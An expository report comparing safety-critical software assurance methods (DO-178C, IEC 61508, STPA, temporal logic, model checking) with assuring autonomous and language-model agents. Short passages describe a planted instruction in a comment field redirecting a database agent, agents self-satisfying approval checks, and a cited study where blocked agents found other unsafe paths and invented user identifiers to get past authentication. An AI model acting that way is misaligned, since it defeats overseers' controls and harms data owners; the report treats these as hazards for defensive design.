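# High-assurance design of autonomous agents compared with safety-critical software engineering

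## What high assurance means and how safety-critical software achieves it

High-assurance design is the engineering of systems whose failure could kill people or cause other serious damage. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the properties its makers claim. High assurance means the evidence is strong enough to trust the system with people's lives. Over several decades, makers of aircraft, trains, cars and industrial plant have developed methods for producing such evidence, and standards bodies have written many of them down. Researchers and companies now want to apply these methods, or replacements for them, to agents, which are systems that choose their own actions towards a goal based on what they perceive of their surroundings. Examples include a delivery robot and a program that reads a mailbox and books travel.

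Rouff and Watkins (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Survey*, report no clear agreement among practitioners on where ordinary automation ends and autonomy begins. They cite a ten-level scale from 1978 that runs from full operator control to a system that decides for itself whether to do a job at all, and suggest that one could draw the line at level seven, where the system does the whole job and tells the operator afterwards. They treat autonomy as a special problem because independence from a human adds complexity, which makes errors more likely, and removes the person who might have stopped an error from doing harm.

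Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do, while validation checks that the specification is the right one. If a robot lawn mower is specified to stop on touching an obstacle and does so, it passes verification, but the specification fails validation if the blade can reach a child's foot before the casing touches anything. An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorous development must be, based on the harm a failure could do. Civil aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL) E to A, industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, each listed from least to most strict.

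### Three kinds of agent

How hard an agent is to assure depends largely on what produces its decisions. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, programmers write the decision logic explicitly. The program holds beliefs about the world, goals, and a library of plans with conditions for their use. On every cycle it updates its beliefs from the sensors, selects a plan whose conditions hold, and follows that plan until it succeeds, fails or is no longer relevant. An engineer can find the lines of code responsible for a decision.

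A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many numerical settings, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. In operation, the controller turns sensor readings into a steering angle or motor command. Nobody wrote the rules for doing this, but the controller has a single job with a known list of inputs and outputs.

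In a language-model agent, a large language model decides which software tools to call and in what order. A user types a task in ordinary language, and the model produces text that a surrounding program interprets as a command, such as to search a database or run some code. The program returns the result to the model as more text, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer. The model is a learned component, but it can take any action that its connected tools allow.

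Real systems mix these designs. A drone may use BDI logic to choose among plans and a neural network to recognise the landing pad. The part with the weakest evidence limits what anyone can claim for the whole system.

### From a failure to a software level

This report compares all of them with ordinary safety-critical software, whose methods are easiest to understand when applied to a single function. The example here is the ground spoilers of an airliner, panels on top of the wing that swing up after touchdown. They cut the wing's lift and press the wheels onto the runway so that the brakes can grip. The design below is simplified, but the procedure is the one aircraft makers follow.

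Engineers assess the severity of possible failures before anyone writes software. ARP4754B is the industry guideline for developing aircraft and their systems. According to LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, engineers following it carry out a functional hazard assessment and then allocate assurance levels to the subsystems. In the assessment, they list the ways each function could go wrong, called "failure conditions", and judge the effects. For example, spoilers that stay down after landing lengthen the landing run, but spoilers that rise during the approach, a hundred feet above the ground, could make the aircraft crash.

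The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) classes a failure condition as catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and sets an allowable probability for each severity class. *DesCert* (2022) gives the matching software levels under DO-178C, the aviation software standard. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives developers must meet at each level.

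| Severity of the failure condition | Allowable average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major: significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
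| Minor: slight loss of margin, some discomfort | on the order of 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | no requirement | E | none |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, one in a billion, applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to crashes overall, and an airliner has many such conditions. Because the requirement is worded as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times higher. The aim is that a given condition should not occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that fly 60,000 hours each accumulates 60 million hours, so at 10⁻⁹ per hour the expected number of occurrences of any one condition is 0.06.

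Besides meeting the number, a design must ensure that no single failure can lead to a catastrophic condition, so the signal that the aircraft is on the ground must come from more than one sensor. Multiple failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. This rule is hard to meet in software because two computers running the same program on the same inputs will produce the same error at the same moment. A second copy therefore gives no protection against a programming error.

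### From requirements to independently checked code

The spoilers' worst failure is catastrophic, so their software is assigned Level A. Developers then follow DO-178C, a standard completed in 2011 by a joint committee of RTCA, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart. Under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, an applicant who uses the standard should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce the records to demonstrate it.

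*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes four development steps. Developers turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements and a software architecture, then into source code, and finally into object code loaded on the flight computer. Reviewers and testers check the output of each step, both on its own and against the output of the previous step.

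For the spoilers, a high-level requirement might be to extend them when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has either armed them or selected reverse thrust. The low-level requirements fix details such as how many successive sensor readings count as "on the ground". Trace records link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, so an auditor can follow the links from requirement to code and tests, or back. Sometimes the developers add their own requirement, perhaps a half-second delay to filter out sensor bounce. They must then send this "derived" requirement back to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment, because even half a second may be significant on a short wet runway.

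DO-178C gives few reasons for its objectives. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the standard's unstated argument. They found two central claims: that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and that the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements. Most of the other objectives, such as those on planning and configuration control, serve to justify confidence in these two claims. The requirements added between Level B and Level A serve only this purpose. Developers of software that could destroy an aircraft have to prove much the same things as developers of software that could injure a few passengers, but more thoroughly and with more independent checking.

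Independence here means that someone other than the person who produced an item verifies it. Holloway and Graydon identify thirteen verification objectives that require independence at Level B, including the check that source code complies with the low-level requirements. For Level A, *DO-178C Guidance* from Rapita Systems, another testing-tool vendor, gives a total of 33 of the 71 objectives, while other published tables give 30. RTCA does not publish the standard for free, so the figure is best taken as "about thirty".

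### What structural coverage measures

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems is impossible or impractical, so engineers use structural coverage to measure how thoroughly a finite set of tests has exercised the code. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision, such as the one in an "if" statement, come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). According to Rapita Systems' comparison of the criteria, which it credits to NASA, MC/DC differs from the others in requiring the tests to show that each condition inside a decision independently affects the outcome.

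The spoiler rule is to extend if *on ground* and (*armed* or *reverse selected*). As NASA notes in its guidance on such tests, three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations. According to LDRA, MC/DC can be achieved with as few as n + 1 tests for n conditions, which is four here.

| Test | On ground | Armed | Reverse selected | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | extend |
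| 2 | false | true | false | stay down |
| 3 | true | false | false | stay down |
| 4 | true | false | true | extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in *on ground*, and the result changes, which shows that this condition independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for *armed*, and tests 3 and 4 for *reverse selected*. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage, even though the pilot doesn't select reverse thrust in either test.

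Code that has been tested to full MC/DC can still be wrong. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (*on ground* and *armed*) or *reverse selected*. All four tests still give the correct result and achieve full MC/DC on this faulty code. But the program will now raise the spoilers in flight whenever the reverse-thrust signal comes on, which is the catastrophic case. A tester who started from a written requirement that the spoilers stay down in flight would try *on ground* false with *reverse selected* true, and would find the fault. Developers therefore derive their tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards. Any code that the tests don't reach then indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody asked for.

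### Why the software has no failure rate

No one following this procedure calculates the probability that the spoiler software will fail. DO-178C governs how developers build and check software, and reaching Level A does not establish a failure rate for that software. The FAA separates failures, in which a component stops working as intended, from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Hardware wears out and breaks at rates that engineers can estimate from experience, and those rates go into the 10⁻⁹ calculation. A coding error, such as a misplaced bracket, is present from the time someone types it. The applicant addresses errors through development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that people have found and corrected them. The severity of the possible effects determines how rigorous that work must be.

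It is easy to lose this distinction. Rapita Systems prints a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ or less beside Level A, in the same table as the objectives, and a reader could well conclude that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours. The number belongs to the failure condition of the aircraft. (How much testing it would take to demonstrate such a rate for software is a question of statistics, and the answer is discouraging.)

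IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, is easy to misread in the same way, because its safety integrity levels (SILs) do come with failure rates. For a safety function in continuous or frequent use, SIL 1 corresponds to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level lowers that range by a factor of ten, to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4. For a function that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed, which ranges from between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ at SIL 1 down to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. These bands apply to the whole safety function, including its sensors and valves, and manufacturers calculate its failure figure from random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508 too relies on the quality of the development process, with tables that list techniques and how strongly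 each is recommended at each SIL.

### Prescribed methods and stated goals

A prescriptive standard specifies what developers must do, and the technique tables in IEC 61508 are largely prescriptive. Goal-based regulation specifies what the system must achieve and leaves the developer to show, with evidence, that it does. The developer usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

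Aviation combines the two. The law that applies to the spoilers sets a goal: catastrophic failure conditions must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. The FAA describes its guidance as one acceptable means of showing this, but not the only one. Even SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), issued to help companies apply that guideline, is only a recommendation. DO-178C is in between, because it fixes the objectives but, as Holloway and Graydon point out, lets an applicant propose other activities to meet them if the regulator approves.

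A fixed list of required evidence is easier to audit and gives companies some certainty about what will pass, but it becomes outdated and works poorly for new technologies that cannot produce that evidence. A stated goal can accommodate any technology, but the assessor then has to judge an unfamiliar argument on its merits. Several of the listed forms of evidence are unavailable for agents, which limits the choice between the two approaches.

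### Whether the standards work

All this is expensive, but it is unclear whether it makes software safer. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that software in industries such as aviation has a good safety record, but add that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. A workshop in May 2014 discussed how to find out, and Graydon and Holloway (2015) reported on the discussion.

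Some of the difficulty in measuring a standard's effect is permanent. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), a contribution to the workshop, observes that a software project's outcome also depends on the engineers' skill, the management, the tools and the resources, which makes the standard's contribution very hard to isolate. Standards also come out of a social process, match no company's actual practice exactly and leave a good deal to interpretation, so two firms that both conform may have done rather different things. The paper suggests that a better standard, or a higher level within one, should remove more of the uncertainty about requirements and implementation, which is a more modest claim than a demonstrated link to accident rates.

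*On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014), which draws on assessors' experience, is more pessimistic. It concludes that a product's fitness for safe use can only become clear through use. It sees little hope of determining fitness at delivery, although better standards could make the experiment of putting the product into use cheaper. The paper's examples only weakly support this conclusion, because non-disclosure agreements keep them vague and only one concerns a product that was declared conformant and then proved unfit.

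The service record is good evidence for the practice as a whole. If DO-178C regularly let dangerous coding errors through, decades of flying with such software should have exposed it. But we can't tell from the record how much the standard, or any one part of it, contributed to safety, because the software flies in aircraft with redundant hardware, scheduled maintenance and a trained crew. The FAA counts crew procedures among the design principles that make an aircraft fail-safe. The committee that wrote DO-178C can't settle the question from its own knowledge either. Holloway and Graydon recall that its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little on the reasons, and even less on why an objective belongs to one level and not another.

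An aircraft maker can keep the full set of safety practices without knowing how much each one contributes. The developer of an agent often has to give some of them up. A neural network cannot supply traceability, for example, so the developer needs to know how much of the safety depended on it, and the evidence to answer that does not exist.

### Five assumptions that agents strain

The established standards were developed for software that people write line by line. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, lists the ways machine learning differs from such software. Language-model agents differ from it even more, and BDI agents much less.

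Engineers are supposed to know what the system must do before they build it. DO-178C takes the system requirements as given, and Holloway and Graydon warn that following the standard may therefore produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. They also found no specific objective that requires developers to show that the software requirements are complete. This weakness predates agents. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software that behaved as specified repeatedly pushed the nose down on data from one faulty sensor. Engineers can at least write requirements for each of a BDI agent's plans. A learned controller's intended behaviour is implicit in the training examples, and no list of "shall" statements captures what a pedestrian looks like. A language-model agent receives its actual task from a user after it has gone into service.

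Traceability presumes that each piece of code exists because of some requirement. Engineers can trace a BDI plan to a requirement, but they can't do this for the weights of a neural network because they can't tell what purpose the weights serve. Coverage is also less informative for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100%, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. The written instructions given to a language-model agent are readable, but nothing links a sentence in them to particular weights or guarantees that the model will act on it.

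A passed test counts as evidence because engineers expect the same input to produce the same result again. Learned controllers are more repeatable than their reputation suggests. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and they worry more about unusual inputs and small discrepancies between the training computers and those on the aircraft. Language-model agents, however, usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different sequence of tool calls, and one successful run shows only that the agent can succeed.

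Aircraft developers have to plan for a limited range of conditions. The FAA requires applicants to consider the flight envelope in the manual and external conditions such as turbulence and lightning, but only up to the severity established by certification standards and precedent. Its definition of an external event excludes sabotage, which aviation covers in separate security guidance. Developers of self-driving cars try to set similar limits with an operational design domain, the stated conditions for which they claim safety. Conditions on public roads are harder to limit this way, and Rouff and Watkins point to accidents that happened after millions of miles of testing. An agent that reads web pages and e-mail takes in text from strangers, some of whom may want it to misbehave, so sabotage is part of its normal environment.

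Finally, approval applies to a particular configuration, and any change requires reassessing which evidence still holds. A neural network with frozen weights can meet this requirement, unlike a controller that keeps learning in service, and the first machine-learning approvals in aviation are limited to frozen networks. The operator of a language-model agent may not control its configuration, because the model's supplier can update it remotely, users connect new tools, and the agent's stored notes from earlier tasks affect its later behavior.

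## From hazards to requirements that an agent can be checked against

To check an agent, engineers need to know what it must not do. In most industries they work this out from hazards, which they usually look for by asking what could break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects upwards. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event, such as spoilers rising in flight, and work down through "and" and "or" branches to the failures that could cause it. If they know how often the parts fail, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

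### Harm without a broken part

An agent can do harm while every part of it is working. For example, a language-model agent might maintain an online shop's customer database, with permission to change live data. An employee asks it to delete old test data, and it deletes a table called *tmp_customers*, where a colleague had stored real customer records two years earlier. The password was right, the network delivered a valid command and the database carried it out. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would list a lost connection, a full disk and a crashed model server, but not this event. An analyst could add "agent deletes the wrong table" to a fault tree, but would have no failure rate for it, and the entry wouldn't define when a deletion is wrong.

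Car makers met the same problem with driver assistance. A camera that is working properly can still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. The industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so a second standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It addresses harm from functions that are inadequate for the situation and from misuse the maker could have foreseen. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they improve the function or restrict where it may operate. They search for unknown ones through simulation and road driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

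The misleading table name is a triggering condition in this sense. But the search for unknown scenarios transfers poorly to the database agent. Test drivers can sample the kinds of road the car will later drive on, while the agent's situations depend on whatever its users and strangers write.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, examines control instead of components. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) outlines its four steps, following the handbook by the method's inventors. Analysts first define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. They then look for commands that would be unsafe in some context, and finally work out how each could occur.

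### From loss to safety constraint

The shop wants to avoid two losses: permanently losing customer records it needs, and breaking privacy law. The hazard that can lead to the first is that needed records are missing from the production database, which becomes a permanent loss if the backup is missing or out of date. The hazard that can lead to the second is that the database still holds data a customer has asked the shop to erase, which becomes a breach once the legal deadline passes.

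In the control structure, an employee gives the agent a task, the agent sends commands to the database, and the database returns rows or error messages. A database administrator can approve or refuse deletions. An analyst using STPA then considers four ways each command, in this case deletion, could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the deletion command |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent does not delete a customer's data after a valid erasure request |
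| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent deletes a table that looks like test data but holds real customers |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old table before the copy to the new one has finished |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A clean-up job runs past the listed rows and removes current customers |

Analysts next look for the causes. The table may have a misleading name, or the agent may act as though it were still working on the test copy from an earlier step. The agent may also have read an instruction to empty the table that a stranger typed in a comment field. No part has failed in any of these cases. Analysts turn each unsafe action into a safety constraint. For the wrongful deletion, one constraint is that the agent must not delete production data until the administrator has approved the deletion.

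No step in this procedure confirms that the analysts' list is complete. According to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), STPA and safety analysis in general become complex when applied to modern systems, and experts' subjective opinions can make the results inconsistent or biased.

### From the constraint to a formula

A program cannot check an English sentence reliably, so engineers often rewrite constraints in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for how things change over the course of a run. A run is a series of steps, and a proposition is a statement that is true or false at each step. Here *delete* is true whenever the agent deletes production data, and *approve* whenever an approval arrives. LTL adds these operators to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" (written →):

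- G *p* ("globally"): *p* is true now and at every later step.
- F *p* ("finally"): *p* is true now or at some later step.
- X *p* ("next"): *p* is true at the next step.
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* is true now or at some later step, and *p* is true at every step before that.

The formula G(*approve* → F *delete*) means that every approval eventually leads to a deletion. It is easily mistaken for a translation of "always, deletion only after approval" because it mentions the right events in the right order. But it requires nothing at steps without an approval, so it permits unapproved deletions.

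The formula (not *delete*) U *approve* forbids deletion before approval, but U ("until") also requires approval to arrive eventually, so a harmless agent that never asks for approval and never deletes anything would violate it. The usual form of the constraint is therefore (not *delete*) W *approve*, where W is "weak until" and *p* W *q* means (*p* U *q*) or G *p*.

This version also has a gap, because one approval lifts the ban permanently. If the administrator approves the deletion of one test row on Monday, this version allows the agent to delete everything on Friday. To require a fresh approval each time, the engineer adds "and G(*delete* → X((not *delete*) W *approve*))", which restores the ban after every deletion. A few short runs show the differences.

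| Run | Should it pass? | G(*approve* → F *delete*) | (not *delete*) U *approve* | (not *delete*) W *approve* | W with fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval, no deletion | yes | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Approval, then deletion | yes | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Deletion without approval | no | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Approval, deletion, second deletion | no | pass | pass | pass | fail |

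The shop's other hazard needs its own formula, such as G(*request* → F *delete*), which means that every erasure request eventually leads to a deletion. The formula sets no deadline, so no finite log can prove a violation. The agent also can't obey both rules if the administrator never answers.

### What the formula leaves out

The last formula in the table has the right logic, but *approve* and *delete* are only names. Someone has to decide which events in the real system make them true.

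An approval might be a click by the administrator in a separate program, the word "approved" in an e-mail, a message from another agent, or a line in the agent's own notes. If the system accepts any of the last three, an attacker or the agent itself can satisfy the formula. Even a real approval may be uninformed. An administrator who sees only a request to remove *tmp_customers* will probably agree, and the original accident then happens even though the formula is satisfied. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, add that people who get too many confirmation requests become used to them.

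Deletion is just as hard to define. In SQL, the usual database language, DELETE removes rows and DROP TABLE removes a whole table, so a rule that checks only for DELETE misses the more destructive command. An UPDATE can also erase every address by overwriting it with a blank, without deleting any rows.

The agent may also reach the same result another way. It could write a script for the server to run overnight, shorten the period after which old records expire, or remove the disk through the cloud provider's control panel. The agent need not be malicious to do this, because agents often try something else when they get an error message. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes an experiment on enforcing rules at run time in which agents found other unsafe paths after being blocked, and invented user identifiers to get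 past authentication.

### STPA on language-model agents, and an older approach

Doshi and colleagues carried out much the same analysis on a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, update events and send e-mail. In their example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. The harm comes from the combination of tools, each of which worked correctly.

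Doshi and colleagues' version of STPA starts with the people involved. The analyst lists what each person values, restates each value as a loss (for privacy, a leak) and asks which behaviour could cause it. For the calendar agent, this produces two requirements: notifications must not contain private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly notify everyone attending a changed event. They turn the first into a rule about data flow. Event details are private from anyone not attending, and no e-mail may contain data that is private from its recipient. They turn the second into a rule about order, which says each update must be "directly followed" by one e-mail to every attendee. The second rule still needs interpretation, because with three attendees only one e-mail can come directly after the update.

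They then modelled the design in Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a set length for violations. Without the rules it quickly found leaks, and with them it found none, while useful runs remained possible. This is a result about a model, since software to intercept real tool calls was still future work. It also depends on correct labels, because a rule about private data can't stop a leak of data that someone labelled public. Doshi and colleagues limit their claims to agents with a narrow task, and argue that a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for precise safety requirements. (Some researchers nevertheless want to specify safety for very general agents.)

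*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that performs STPA. The controllers in the analysis include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. The analysis produced 29 principles, each tied to a specific point in the code that enforces it. This helps traceability, which is otherwise weak in language-model agents, although it links hazards to the code around the model and not to the model's weights.

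Tropos and Prometheus, two agent design methods from the early 2000s, start from what people want and derive agents from those goals. In Tropos, analysts draw the people and organisations involved, their goals and how they depend on one another, then add the future system as another actor and break its goals down into plans. Prometheus developers list goals, example scenarios, inputs and actions, group these into agents, and write each agent's plans. Both methods fit BDI agents well because an engineer can trace a plan back to the goal it serves. But a list of goals leaves out most side effects. The goal "keep the database tidy" can lead to a plan for deleting old tables, and the basic methods don't require the designer to ask when that plan would be dangerous, as STPA does with its four types of unsafe control action.

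### Can language models write the specification?

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently, so many researchers want language models to translate for them. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. Their best-known figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct, meaning that they preserved the meaning of the original text. They warn that a checker using a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan. They also rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims.

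The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) and are results for two models on one benchmark, not a range across studies. The language is PDDL, in which one file describes the possible actions and another gives the starting situation and the goal. The models had to write the second file from an English description. The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of a description and its correct file. A program generated them from templates for three toy worlds: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that decides whether two files describe the same problem, even when they state the goal differently.

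Without examples, GPT-4o produced files that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, scored 34.2% after extra training on the task. Some errors were fairly superficial. The models kept adding object types, which are common in published versions of two of these worlds but absent from the version in the prompt. Scores rose considerably when the graders ignored this.

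These numbers are now out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on about 60 problems from the same benchmark. They found that 93.2% of its final files were equivalent to the reference, or 98.3% when the prompt included one worked example. The results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the sample is tiny and the model could revise its answer twice after automatic feedback, although its first attempts were already 93.2% correct without the example and 96.6% with it. The model may also have seen the benchmark in training, since it has been public since 2024.

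Rosa and colleagues' most useful result for safety is that four files passed every check despite describing the wrong problem. They were among the 59 files that GPT-5.5 completed without an example, all of which passed a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a second language model acting as critic. The critic agreed with human judgement on only 13 of the 24 files compared. Problems that involve time and quantities also remain difficult. GPT-5.5's files for these often passed the checks but seldom matched the reference, though a mismatch does not prove an error, because the comparison requires almost the same encoding.

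Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, set a narrower task. Employees of their video game testing company wrote 90 goals in everyday language, half of which the given planning model could not express. Six LLMs from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones. This is a bad way to fail on a safety requirement, because the engineer gets a tidy formula for something the system cannot check.

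Planning goals describe tasks rather than prohibitions, so these results are only indirect evidence about safety rules. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The best model, GPT 5.2, was right on a single try 83% of the time, and the weakest, GPT 5-mini, 63%. At 83%, a project with 40 requirements would get about seven wrong formulas and would have to identify them.

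The models did worst on permissions and exclusions. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. Typically, the formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when one did. G(*approve* → F *delete*) has the same flaw, because it does not forbid deletion without prior approval. Another requirement let only the person who started a call talk while the others listened. The models often omitted one of its two parts, and 27% of the translations were correct. "Deletion only after approval" is also a requirement of this kind.

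Newcomb and Ochoa let the models choose their own propositions, and badly formed ones were still among the most common errors. Results are much worse when a formula must use names that already exist in a system. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o scored only 8.3% on this task, mostly because it used names that didn't match the ones provided. The paper's own system scored 27.8%. The general-purpose models in that test are old, so newer ones would probably do better. Conventional software also helps. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised a small model's score from 31.4% to 67.1% by enforcing correct syntax and supplying relevant examples.

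A language model can therefore produce a good first draft, but somebody who understands the requirement has to check it. Runs like those in the table above are a practical way to check, because an administrator can tell without reading any logic whether "approval, deletion, second deletion" should pass.

### The same problem in pumps and aircraft

Safety-critical projects also have to turn hazards into correct requirements, and they don't always succeed. *DesCert* describes a process in which engineers list the hazards, argue that the list is exhaustive, and write requirements that they must show to be consistent, complete and verifiable. The project wrote its requirements in a restricted language with a precise meaning, which let tools generate tests from them and search them for conflicts. The argument that the list is exhaustive still rests on human judgement, as it does in STPA.

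Requirements are easier to formalise when their words already have a fixed meaning. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) states, in both English and formal notation, that a water tank's pump must be on and its valve closed while the low-level sensor is off. The two versions match almost word for word, because the sensor, pump and valve are signals with a few possible values each. The laboratory applied patterns of this kind to 90% of the requirements for AutoGCAS, which pulls a fighter jet up before it hits the ground. Researchers have also formalised some of the Rules of the Air for agents that fly aircraft.

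Even the pump rule can fail validation. If the sensor sticks in the "off" position, the pump keeps running however full the tank is, and the formula remains true. But an engineer can list the ways a sensor can give a wrong water level, and the pump can move water only by pumping. The database agent can write new programs, so no one can list all its possible actions.

A developer can make the agent more like the pump by replacing its raw SQL access with a single deletion tool that accepts a list of record numbers. *Delete* then refers to one definite event, provided that the agent's other tools can't overwrite or remove records. The administrator can see exactly which records will be deleted. However, the agent can no longer do the unforeseen repairs that the shop may have wanted it for.

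## Proving properties of an agent's decisions

Once engineers have a formula, they can try to prove that an agent obeys it. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a program, or a model of it, can reach and looks for a run that breaks the formula. A successful model check covers every run, not just one as a test does. How far this works depends on what produces the agent's decisions. For a BDI agent, the tool can follow the written plans. Neural networks have no such plans, so they need other tools that analyze the network's arithmetic.

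### A plan that looks safe

Suppose a drone lowers parcels into customers' gardens on a winch. One of its plans might look like this, in a slightly simplified version of Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification:

```
+!deliver : { B over_garden, not B person_below }
   <- lower_winch,
      release_parcel,
      +delivered.
```

The first line contains the trigger, which is the goal of delivering, and a guard in braces with the conditions for using the plan. The drone must believe that it is over the garden and must not believe that anyone is below. A "belief" is only an entry in the program's database. The other lines are steps that perform two actions and then add the belief that the parcel has arrived.

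On each cycle, the drone updates its beliefs but carries out only one step of its plan. Lowering the winch and releasing the parcel therefore happen on different cycles, and new sensor readings can arrive in between.

One safety constraint for this drone is G(*release* → not B *person_below*), where B means "the agent believes". It requires that the drone never release a parcel while it believes that someone is below. The plan can violate this constraint, although a reviewer who looked at the guard would probably conclude otherwise. The drone checks the guard only when it selects the plan, so if a child runs into the garden while the winch is going down, the drone records the new belief and releases the parcel anyway.

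A model checker would find this fault because it checks every sequence of inputs. Two yes/no inputs give four combinations per cycle, or 64 sequences over three cycles, including those in which the garden is empty at first but not later. The programmer can fix the fault by making the release a separate goal whose plan has its own guard.

### Proving the choice, not the outcome

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) turn this idea into a general method, starting from an architecture that many robots and aircraft share. An agent makes the high-level choices, control software carries them out, and hardware does the physical work. They propose different evidence for each layer: model checking for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control software, and real-world testing for the hardware.

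Separating the agent from the control software makes model checking feasible because the agent rarely needs exact sensor values. For example, a drone's control software may track its position to the centimetre, but the agent only receives the fact that the drone is over the garden. This leaves a finite set of situations to explore.

The analyst first lists every input that the agent's program can receive. A tool called AJPF then runs the program and tries both values whenever an input could be true or false. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine, which can return to an earlier point and take the other branch. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) includes combinations of inputs that are unlikely or even physically impossible. The result therefore holds however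 the world behaves, provided that the world affects the agent only through the listed inputs. This method produces a large number of cases, since ten yes/no inputs give 1,024 combinations at every step.

The resulting theorems have the form "if the agent believes X, it never chooses Y", so they don't establish that nobody gets hurt. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for proving properties of the agent's choices rather than their outcomes. Nobody can build a perfect model of the real world, so a proof about real outcomes would always depend on an imperfect one. They also argue that we judge people similarly, regarding someone as behaving safely if they competently choose the safest option given what they know. Their method distinguishes an agent that knowingly chooses something dangerous from one that chooses it because its information was wrong.

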